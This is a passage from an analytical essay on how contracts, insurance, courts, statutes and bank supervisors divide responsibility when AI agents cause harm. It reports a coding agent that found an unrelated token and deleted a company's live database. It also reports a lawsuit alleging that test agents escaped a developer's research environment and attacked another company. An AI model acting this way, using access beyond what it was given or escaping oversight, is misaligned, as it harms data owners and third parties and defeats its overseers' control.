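The argument is weaker for actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing the wrong customer or paying a fraudster, because backups don't help. The deployer can still withhold permission or have a person approve each action, but then it loses much of the benefit of having an agent. If a better check would prevent these losses more cheaply, the vendor should bear at least part of them.

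Contracts can also divide a loss according to what each side did, and vendors already write such terms for copyright claims. OpenAI covers business customers against claims over the agent's output, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. To be covered by Microsoft, customers must leave its filters on and, for products with adjustable safety systems, carry out a published list of precautions. The vendor has a reason to improve its filters because it pays for what they miss, and the customer has a reason to keep them on to stay covered.

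A vendor could offer something similar for deletions, for example by paying half of any loss up to $100,000 if the customer kept the automated check on and had tested its backups within the past month. None of these standard agreements includes such a promise. It would be harder to price than copyright cover, because the size of a loss depends on data the vendor has never seen. It would also discourage customers from changing the vendor's defaults, since a company with good reasons to change a setting might keep the default to avoid losing its cover.

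### Reputation and what customers can see

A vendor that owes nothing under the contract can still lose business when its agent destroys something. In the worked example, the strict setting costs the vendor $4,050 more in friction and prevents 1.04 misses on average. If each miss costs the vendor more than about $3,900 in lost business, it will choose the strict setting even with no legal liability. A one-in-five chance of losing a customer worth $20,000 in profit is enough, since the expected loss is $4,000. For a large account, or a deletion that makes the news, reputation could easily affect the vendor's choice more than the liability cap does.

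But friction affects a vendor's reputation much sooner than misses do. A company would notice the difference between 850 needless blocks and 40 within days, but would have great difficulty noticing the difference between an average of 0.66 misses and 1.7. If misses happen independently, the chance of seeing none over these 10,010 actions is about 51% on the strict setting and 16% on the loose one. Some misses also stay hidden for months, as with an archive that the finance department opens once a year.

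Customers could find the difference sooner by comparing notes, but contracts can make this harder. Salesforce, which sells agents for sales and customer service, has a *Main Services Agreement* (2026) that forbids customers from accessing its services "for purposes of monitoring their availability, performance or functionality", or for benchmarking. The clause may be aimed mainly at competitors, and Salesforce is unlikely to sue a customer for counting its own agent's mistakes. Read literally, though, the clause covers a deployer that runs test cases to measure a false negative rate, as a careful deployer should.

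Deployers also learn little from each other's disputes, because Anthropic and OpenAI send those with business customers to arbitration, which is usually private. If B recovered $20,000 for a deletion that the check should have stopped, Deployer A might never hear of it.

Competition can therefore make things worse when customers see only one kind of error. If two vendors have equally good technology, the one with the looser check will be more pleasant to use in a two-week trial. If both vendors published their false positive and false negative rates on the same set of test actions, a company with a lot to lose could pay more for the stricter product, and a company with only test data could choose the looser one. Anthropic took a useful step in March by publishing both rates.

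Published rates help only customers who know roughly what a miss would cost them and how often their agent will attempt something dangerous. A small retailer may know neither, so it will probably choose by price and convenience even if the vendor discloses everything.

### Insurance

An insurer could do some of this work for small companies. It sees claims from many deployers, so it can learn how often a product's check fails and charge more to cover products that cause larger losses. Premiums would then reflect part of the difference in risk between two agents, so a deployer could compare them without having to understand error rates.

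Ordinary insurance policies often leave gaps. General liability insurance covers claims that others make against a company, so it might cover some claims by the retailer's customers but not the loss of the retailer's own archive. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and related claims arising from generative AI. Each insurer decides whether to use the exclusions, so two companies running the same agent can have very different coverage.

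Cyber insurance is more likely to cover lost data, but many policies are written around attacks by outsiders and may not cover an agent that deletes a database using its own valid login. Some policies also cover accidental system failures, though whether a mistaken deletion qualifies depends on the wording. A deployer should ask its insurer whether such deletions are covered before it gives an agent permission to delete anything.

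Specialised insurance is also available for losses when an AI product performs worse than expected. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering such policies in 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The insurer must first assess the product to establish its expected performance. Such a policy would be more useful to a deployer whose agent's miss rate rose from 17% to 30% after an update than to one that suffered a loss at the 17% rate it had accepted.

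Insurance may also make the deployer less careful, for the same reason that full vendor liability would. Insurers usually respond by setting deductibles and requiring precautions such as backups. They could also require a particular block setting, but only if the vendor offers it.

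## How courts and statutes divide responsibility for an agent's harm

Contracts and insurance determine who pays only among the companies that are party to them. When an agent harms an outsider, or when the companies involved have no agreement, a court has to decide. Most of the law it would apply is much older than AI agents. An incident in April 2026 shows how well that law fits them.

### The PocketOS deletion

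PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental businesses manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* how a coding agent deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April.

The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when its login details didn't work. It searched for others and found a token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. It then used the token to tell Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, to delete a storage volume, which turned out to hold the live database.

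Railway agrees with most of this. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to the whole account and that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. The same deletion through Railway's dashboard would have been delayed for 48 hours, during which anyone at PocketOS could have undone it.

Crane wrote that Railway's customers couldn't limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab said narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token didn't make that option obvious.

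Crane's post also makes the loss look more permanent than it was. When Crane wrote it, the newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. But Railway had separate off-site backups and restored the data about 30 minutes after its chief executive contacted Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). By then, the rental businesses had gone a Saturday without records of the customers arriving to pick up cars. Crane spent that day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

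The agent's "confession" that it had guessed instead of checking, the most widely quoted part of the story, is weak evidence of why it acted. A model asked to explain itself can produce a plausible account whether or not it is true. The token and the deletion command are much better evidence, and nobody disputes them.

| Company | Role | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Deployer | The choice of agent and model, its own written rules for the agent, where it kept tokens, whether it had a copy of its data elsewhere |
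| Cursor | Vendor | The agent's built-in instructions, its checks on commands, what it told customers about those checks |
| Anthropic | Model developer | How readily the trained model acts when it is stuck or unsure |
| Railway | Cloud provider | What a token could do, how long a deletion waited, where backups were stored |

Any of the four could probably have prevented the disruption. Railway neither sold nor used the agent, but its API carried out every deletion request that had a valid token, so Railway had in effect set a block threshold of 100% for those deletions.

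### Carelessness

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom the careless party owed that care. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, California generally holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that the victims brought the injuries on themselves.

American courts sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner is careless to skip a precaution that would cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the injury it would cause. An agent's block threshold comes from nearly the same comparison.

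Hand's formula also counts injuries to other people. For the retailer whose agent merges customer accounts, counting the shopper's loss as well as its own would lower the threshold from 20% to about 1.2%. Courts rarely do this calculation and rarely have the numbers for it. But if the company had written down a threshold of 20%, the shopper's lawyer could use that document as strong evidence against it.

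Negligence also depends on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable party would have anticipated this kind of harm, even if not the exact sequence of events. A month before the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic had published examples of overeager behaviour in which its models deleted code branches and misused a login token. Neither Anthropic nor a vendor building on its models could easily argue that nobody expected such behaviour. Railway would also have trouble, because Crane quotes its chief executive as first saying that this shouldn't be possible and that Railway had tests for it.

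On these facts, Railway looks the most exposed to liability of the four. It had already built a 48-hour delay for deletions made through its dashboard but hadn't applied it to deletions made by software. Keeping a deleted volume for two days costs little compared with losing a customer's business records. Railway has since added the delay everywhere. American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, because that would discourage repairs, but the dashboard's delay existed before the accident.

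PocketOS was arguably careless as well. It left a powerful token where an agent could read it and relied on one provider for both its data and its backups. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. This is a fair defense of storing the token but a weaker one for the backups, since by Crane's own account Railway documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

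Suppose a rental business proves an economic loss of $10,000, and a jury assigns 40% of the fault to Railway, 30% to PocketOS, 20% to Cursor and 10% to Anthropic. In California, the business could usually collect the full $10,000 from any one of them. That company would then have to pursue the others for their shares. If PocketOS sued for its own loss, the court would reduce its damages by 30%.

The rental business might never get that far, because courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by local businesses that had lost income when a gas leak emptied their neighbourhood. The leak hadn't injured their owners or damaged their property. Cursor, Anthropic and Railway could all argue that a lost Saturday's trade is also a purely financial loss. The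 rental businesses could instead sue PocketOS under their contracts with it, subject to any exclusions in those contracts.

This limit matters more for office agents than for most technologies. Cars and drugs injure people, but an agent that deletes records, pays the wrong supplier or emails the wrong customer mostly causes financial loss. A court may therefore count a much smaller *L* than people actually suffer, and a company worried only about lawsuits would set its threshold too loosely.

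### Defective products

A manufacturer can be liable under product liability law for harm caused by a defective product, even if it was careful. Under one common American test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous.

For an agent, the alternative design could be a stricter check. A claimant could cite, for example, the error rates Anthropic published for its check in Claude Code. The first stage alone missed fewer harmful actions than the full check, so the claimant could argue that the vendor had already built a stricter alternative. The vendor could reply that the first stage alone also blocked about twenty times as many harmless actions, and that most customers would find it unusable. Both arguments are reasonable, and the answer would depend on what the agent was doing.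 Vendors that publish their error rates give claimants evidence that other vendors keep private, which is unfortunate because customers need those figures.

American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's death to proceed with product liability claims about the design of Character.AI's chatbot app. Even where software counts as a product, product liability usually excludes purely financial loss, so it would probably do little for PocketOS or its customers.

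The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An agent already on sale by that date stays under the old rules, although a substantial update could bring it under the new ones.

Under the directive, a manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from something still within its control, such as a software update or the lack of a security update. A vendor that remotely loosens an agent's check therefore can't defend itself by arguing that the version it first sold was safe. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a claimant might sue both the vendor and the model developer. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to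 prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. A contract can't limit these rights, so vendors' liability caps don't protect them against such a claim.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses.

| Loss caused by a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A machine under the agent's control injures a visitor | Yes |
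| The agent wipes somebody's private photographs | Yes |
| PocketOS loses its database | No, because PocketOS is a company and uses the data for business |
| A rental business loses a day's bookings | No, for the same reasons |
| A traveller without a car has to pay for a taxi | No, because the traveller suffered no injury and lost no property or data |

A shopper whose purchase records disappear in a bad merge is a harder case, since the retailer also uses those records for business. None of the losses Crane describes would qualify. The directive does not limit the vendors' contract terms for losses between businesses.

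### Whose act it was

In law, "agent" has long meant a person or company with authority to act for another, called the principal. An AI agent can't be an agent in this sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Courts can still borrow from the rules about legal agents when deciding whose act something was.

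A principal is bound by what its legal agent does within the authority the principal has given. That authority covers what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want, given the instructions and the principal's aims. If PocketOS had asked a human contractor to fix something in a test system, the contractor wouldn't reasonably conclude that the task included using a password meant for another job to delete storage. Under this standard, a sensible agent asks first when it isn't clear that the principal would agree.

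Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose them carefully. In law, a worker usually counts as an employee if the employer has the right to control how the work is done. By this test, the deployer and the vendor of an AI agent can each partly resemble an employer. PocketOS chose the task, but Cursor and Anthropic had largely determined how the agent would carry it out, including the level of confidence required before it deleted something. The more of an agent's behaviour the vendor fixes, the less the deployer resembles an employer.

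So far, tribunals have readily held deployers responsible for what their software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

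The tribunal that decided *Moffatt* handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case didn't involve the company that supplied the chatbot, so it couldn't settle how an airline and its supplier should share such a loss. *Moffatt* therefore supports a claim by the rental businesses against PocketOS but doesn't help PocketOS with a claim against Cursor.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, comes closer to holding the vendor responsible. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's hiring software rejected more than 100 of his applications, and that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims against Workday to continue on the theory that it was the employers' legal agent. According to Mobley, employers had handed the software a traditional part of their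 job, deciding whom to reject. The judge contrasted this with a spreadsheet that only sorts applicants according to the employer's instructions.

In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, so the case so far shows only that a vendor may have to defend against such a claim. The claim also depends on anti-discrimination statutes that extend an employer's duties to its legal agents, and no similar statute covers deleting databases. Courts could still apply the reasoning to other harms, because it makes a vendor's responsibility grow with the share of the decision that its product takes over. A vendor that insists on choosing the block threshold for every customer takes over more of the decision, so it may bear more responsibility than the seller of a spreadsheet would.

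*Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, develops the comparison with agency law. Principals have always had to deal with agents who know more than they do, have discretion and may be disloyal. Kolt argues that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may work badly for software that acts very fast and makes decisions that are hard to interpret. Kolt therefore calls for new ways to make agents' activity visible and to assign liability for it.

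PocketOS had given its agent written rules, but the deletion took nine seconds, which left no time for monitoring, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter a program. A principal can sue a human agent who exceeds their authority, but an AI agent has no money, so whatever share of the blame a person would have carried has to go to one of the companies. Agency law doesn't determine which one, because it assumes that one principal gives the instructions, and here three companies did, if training counts as instruction. Kolt's comparison is therefore much more useful for identifying what goes wrong than for dividing liability.

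### Blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46.

Cursor, Anthropic and PocketOS would all fall under this rule if California law applied. Railway probably wouldn't, because it did none of those things with the agent. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions. Railway could still use that claim in court to argue that PocketOS was at fault.

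The section also leaves defendants free to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company therefore cannot argue that nobody is to blame, but it can still argue that another company is. A defendant could also recast an argument about autonomy as one about foreseeability. For example, a vendor might accept that autonomy is no defence but tell a jury that nobody could have predicted what happened. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), acknowledged that systems that learn can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply tests based on foreseeability and blame.

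That argument will weaken as incidents accumulate. After PocketOS, a vendor can't plausibly claim it was unforeseeable that an agent might find a stray token and delete live data, and neither can a deployer who has read about the incident.

### Who judges the risk acceptable in advance

Lawsuits come after the harm and set a risk tolerance only indirectly, by making some choices expensive. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, assigns the decision about risk tolerance before any harm occurs. It distinguishes the "provider", which develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, from the "deployer", which uses the system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. In the PocketOS case, Cursor would be the provider and PocketOS the deployer.

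Article 9 requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system. Both the risk that remains from each hazard after safety measures and the overall remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The sentence doesn't specify who makes this judgment, but Article 16 makes providers responsible for meeting this group of requirements. The provider therefore decides how much risk is acceptable, subject to the regulators who enforce the Act.

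The Act requires the provider to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The provider must also take into account the knowledge and training it can expect of deployers. It must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has set in advance and that suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't specify the thresholds, so two providers of similar products could choose very different ones.

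The deployer's duties under Article 26 are mainly about using the system properly. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and stop using it.

A deployer has some freedom to set a different risk tolerance. Article 25 makes it a provider, with all a provider's duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, but changes that the original provider planned for in its initial assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A provider could therefore assess a range of block thresholds and let each deployer choose within it, so that a hospital and an advertising firm could use different settings without either becoming a provider. If the provider assesses only one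 setting, a deployer that finds a way to change it takes a serious legal risk, even if the new setting is stricter.

These rules wouldn't have applied to PocketOS, even in Europe. The Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or has a listed use, such as hiring, credit scoring or education. Workday's software would qualify. A coding agent that maintains a car rental database generally wouldn't, however much damage it could do. Anthropic would have separate duties as the developer of a general-purpose model, including giving information about the model to companies that build on it.

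The original text applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

*Regulating AI Agents* (March 2026) claims that the Act's duties for deployers are too light. The PocketOS case gives the claim some support. The deployer decided what the agent could access, and that decision contributed as much as anything in the product to the loss of the database after a login error. A provider can't inspect each customer's files for stray tokens. Requiring deployers to follow the provider's instructions does little when those instructions can't describe the deployer's systems.

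Heavier duties would make most sense where others bear the loss. PocketOS had strong reasons to protect its own database but didn't know what the token could do, and a statutory duty wouldn't have supplied that information. It had weaker reasons to protect the rental businesses' Saturday operations, particularly if its contracts limited what it would owe them. A duty to restrict an agent's access or to test backups could strengthen those reasons.

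European deployers also have duties under the EU's data protection law, which already requires companies that hold personal data to be able to restore access to it promptly after an incident. A database of people who have booked cars would clearly be covered. The gap is therefore smaller than it looks from the AI Act alone, and is widest for business records that contain no personal data. A small company may be able to do only what a vendor's documentation explains, so new duties for deployers would work badly unless vendors had to disclose more to them.

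### What regulators have said and done

The US has no comparable federal statute, and its main consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doesn't want one yet. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told Congress in April 2026 that the agency would use its existing powers against deceptive AI claims and AI-assisted fraud but shouldn't become an overall regulator of AI, according to *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'* (Koenig, 2026).

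Ferguson was more direct about agents at a Reuters event on 25 September. He argued that when somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals. Ferguson also criticised language that makes agents sound like people as a way for companies to avoid liability. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports his message that businesses using agents can't give up responsibility when something goes wrong.

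Comparing an agent to a tool works when a company tells the agent to post fake reviews. The comparison is less helpful for PocketOS, where nobody told the agent to delete anything. With most tools, responsibility for harm that nobody ordered sometimes falls on the owner and sometimes on the manufacturer.

Ferguson's record suggests that he prefers to pursue users rather than makers. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He argued that the agency shouldn't punish a developer because other people might misuse a general tool. The FTC cancelled the order a year later, but it is now investigating developers too. The Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that the agency plans to seek information and testimony from executives at leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

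Zweifel-Keegan also concludes that Ferguson's remark, "audit trails tell the real story", creates a federal standard in practice, under which companies will need detailed logs of who authorised what. One conference remark is weak evidence of a standard, but keeping logs is still good advice because a deployer without them would have trouble proving which company's choice caused a loss. Private companies can't sue under the FTC's statute, so even aggressive FTC enforcement wouldn't necessarily get PocketOS any money.

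Criminal and civil hacking laws are harder to apply to agents. In Senate subcommittee testimony described by Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm pointed out that the main American hacking statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks in on its own initiative, there may be no person with the necessary intent. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, proposes avoiding such problems by judging companies on whether their AI's conduct met an objective standard of reasonable behaviour. Courts would then not have to look for a state of mind in software, but they would still have to decide how much caution is reasonable, which brings them back to the comparison of costs in Hand's formula.

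California's suit against OpenAI is the largest test so far of how a state can respond to an agent's harm. Unlike PocketOS, it involves no customer who could share the blame, because OpenAI was testing its own models and was therefore both developer and deployer. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from November 2026, concerns agents that escaped OpenAI's research environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack allegedly involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, and has since admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

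No court has yet tested these allegations. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation.

The state bases its argument on foreseeability and control. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models could take destructive steps to finish a task, deliberately left out safeguards that its public products have, and tested the models in an environment with known kinds of weakness. On this view, whoever removes a safeguard is responsible for the harm it would have prevented. The same reasoning could count against a deployer that switches off its agent's checks, or against a vendor that loosens them in an update.

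Another argument in the complaint is that businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from a developer's experiments. This argument is strong for Hugging Face, which had no dealings with those agents, but weaker for PocketOS, which chose to use an agent and could have kept another backup.

California is suing under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws. It wants penalties and court orders, which could change how OpenAI tests its models but wouldn't by themselves compensate anyone for a loss. The unfair competition claim may matter more to ordinary vendors, because it rests partly on the allegation that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards, and vendors of agents make similar assurances. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop actions that would destroy a live system. If a court found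 such a statement misleading, a customer who had relied on it could sue under the same law, but would generally recover only what it had paid the vendor. For PocketOS, that might mean a refund of its Cursor subscription but no compensation for the lost Saturday.

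## What bank supervisors require of firms that use models they did not build

Bank supervisors try to prevent harm by examining how banks manage their risks, and they have worked for decades on a problem much like the deployer's. Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, which payments look fraudulent and what their investments are worth. They buy many of these models from vendors that keep the workings secret. American supervisors have long accepted this, but they have expected banks to run their own tests of the models and to answer for the decisions they make with them.

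### The 2011 standard

For fifteen years the American standard was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers usually call SR 11-7. It defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Model risk is the chance that a bank will be harmed by relying on model results that were "incorrect or misused".

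A sound model can still cause losses if a bank misuses it. For example, a score that predicts well which credit card customers will repay may predict badly for farmers, whose income arrives once a year. A bank that relied on the score for farm loans would be making a mistake even though the model was built correctly.

Validation tests whether a model works for the bank's intended use. Reviewers first examine the model's design and the evidence behind it, then monitor the model while the bank uses it and compare its predictions with what happened. The agencies wanted each model reviewed at least once a year and validated again after any material change. If a bank couldn't test a model properly before using it, perhaps because it had too little data, it had to tell senior managers and make up for the uncertainty with other controls.

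The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get the model changed. They need a reason to find faults, the skill to find them and enough influence to have them fixed. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model lacks a reason to find faults, and a junior analyst whom nobody listens to lacks the influence to have them fixed.

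The agencies did not think that a model's users alone could provide this challenge, because users rarely question a result that favours them. The same is true of agents, because staff notice needless blocks much sooner than misses. A company that adjusts its agent in response to their complaints will therefore tend to loosen it.

The bank still set its own risk tolerance. The agencies expected board members to make sure that model risk stayed within that tolerance and to order changes if it didn't.

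### What a bank had to do about a vendor's model

The same principles applied to a model the bank bought, with some changes to the method. The bank first had to obtain evidence from the vendor of how the product worked, what it was for and what data the vendor had used to build it, along with test results showing it performed as expected. The vendor also had to state the model's limitations and the uses for which it might be unsuitable. After the sale, the bank was to expect the vendor to keep monitoring the model's performance and to share the results with customers.

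A bank had to validate its own use of a vendor's product rather than rely on the vendor's evidence alone. It had to check whether the vendor's data represented its own customers and compare the model's predictions with its own results. It also had to record any changes it made to the product and why. Small banks could manage without a staff of modellers, but they still had to choose models that suited their size and business.

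Vendors often refused to show their code, so the agencies expected banks to rely more on two tests that don't require it. In sensitivity analysis, the bank changes the inputs slightly and watches the output. For example, it might submit the same loan application twice, once with a missed payment and once without, and check that the missed payment lowers the score by a sensible amount. In benchmarking, the bank runs the same cases through another model and investigates cases where the results differ. The bank also needed a plan for when the vendor stopped supporting the product.

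Supervisors thus put pressure on vendors through the banks that bought from them. A vendor that refused to supply any test results would presumably have struggled to sell to banks whose examiners would ask for them. The pressure worked partly because banks treated the guidance as binding. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule.

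### The 2023 guidance on outside suppliers

In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued joint guidance on banks' relationships with all their suppliers, including those that sell them models. It covers planning, supplier investigation, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination, and calls for more care at each stage when the activity is more important. Its central principle is that using a supplier does not reduce the bank's responsibility to operate safely and legally.

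Under the part on contracts, a bank should consider whether a liability cap, such as those agent vendors use, is in proportion to the loss the bank might suffer. If Deployer B were a bank, it would have to compare a cap of about $20,000 with records worth $500,000. A bank that can't negotiate better terms should work out the remaining risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the bank can look for another supplier, do the work itself or negotiate jointly with other customers.

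This guidance matters more for agents than the model guidance does, because it covers a supplier's product whether or not the product counts as a model. Tyche Consulting, which advises financial firms, says that the 2023 guidance still governs AI that a bank reaches through a vendor. It may not for much longer, because the four federal agencies that supervise banks and credit unions proposed a replacement in September, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). They extended the comment period in mid-November, so the new text was not yet final.

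### The replacement of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), attributes the change to fifteen years of experience, comments from banks and advances in modelling. The OCC issued the same guidance to its banks.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation. But it is much shorter, and its two paragraphs on vendors describe "sound practice", where the old guidance set out what banks should do.

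| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the vendor | The bank should require evidence of the design and suitable test results | Sound practice includes understanding the design, development data and performance |
| The bank's own testing | The bank must validate its own use of the product | Validation is an important element; the bank or an outsider can do it |
| Secret workings | Rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking | The principles still apply, but the vendor section names no substitute tests |
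| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Loss of the vendor | The bank should have a contingency plan | No equivalent |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell fairly describes the expectations for vendor models as "streamlined". A bank that followed the 2011 version would still satisfy the new one. However, a bank that wants test results from a reluctant vendor can no longer cite its supervisor's statement that the vendor should provide them, which was a useful argument.

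The new text also has less force. It "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. According to a footnote, they may still act against illegal, unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who finds that a bank has never tested a credit score it bought must now argue that this is dangerous. Previously, it was enough to show that the bank hadn't followed the guidance. The agencies expect the text to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

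The most important sentence for agents is in another footnote, which excludes generative AI and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". For tools the guidance doesn't cover, a bank's own risk management and governance practices "should guide the determination of appropriate governance and controls". This confirms that the bank has to decide, but gives it no standard for deciding. Banks with good practices will extend them to their agents anyway, and the footnote doesn't explain what banks with poor practices should change.

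The exclusion can also mean that the guidance covers only part of a product. Suppose a bank's agent reads a conventional fraud score, uses a language model to choose an action and then checks that action against a fixed list of forbidden ones. The fraud score counts as a model under the guidance. The list does not, because the new definition leaves out simple rule-based software. The language model, which has the most discretion of the three, is not covered either, because it is generative AI.

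Leaving agents out made sense because much of the 2011 approach assumes a model that produces a number and stays the same between reviews. Applying it rigidly to language models would have taken a lot of effort and produced little assurance. The American Banker article accepts this but argues that the agencies should have put something in its place. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to deal with the risks while they wait for guidance.

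### What examiners ask now

In April the agencies said they would soon publish a request for information about how banks use AI, including agents (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). They had apparently not published it by early December.

By June, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models Not Your AI Agents* sorts their questions into three groups: whether the system can reach data it should not, whether the bank can shut it down if it misbehaves, and whether the bank holds its AI vendors, and the companies behind those vendors, to its own standards. CIMCON sells to banks that worry about such questions, so it may exaggerate how routine they have become, but the questions are sensible. The last one also covers the company that developed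 the model behind a vendor's agent, and the bank may have no contract with that company.

State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have gone further in writing down their questions. In September, their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

The OCC then issued its November framework, which mainly covers generative and agentic AI. It has sixteen components, including one on vendors, and the agency plans to update it regularly. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may document before deploying an agent: its purpose, the data and systems it can reach, the actions it can take, and when a person must step in. A bank may also adapt its validation for models that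 a third party supplies or updates continuously, and may monitor for rare events that could do serious harm as well as for average performance.

Those are good questions for a deployer in any industry. The last is especially useful, because a check can perform very well on average and still fail on the one deletion in a thousand that matters. But the law firm stresses that the framework creates no new expectations or requirements, and nearly every item is worded as something a bank "may" do. The framework leaves the bank free to set its agent's risk tolerance but doesn't help the bank get the information it needs from the vendor.

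Some politicians want supervisors to do more. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants the agencies to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) takes a middle position, saying that the agencies have issued no rules on AI but examiners already have some tools they can use.

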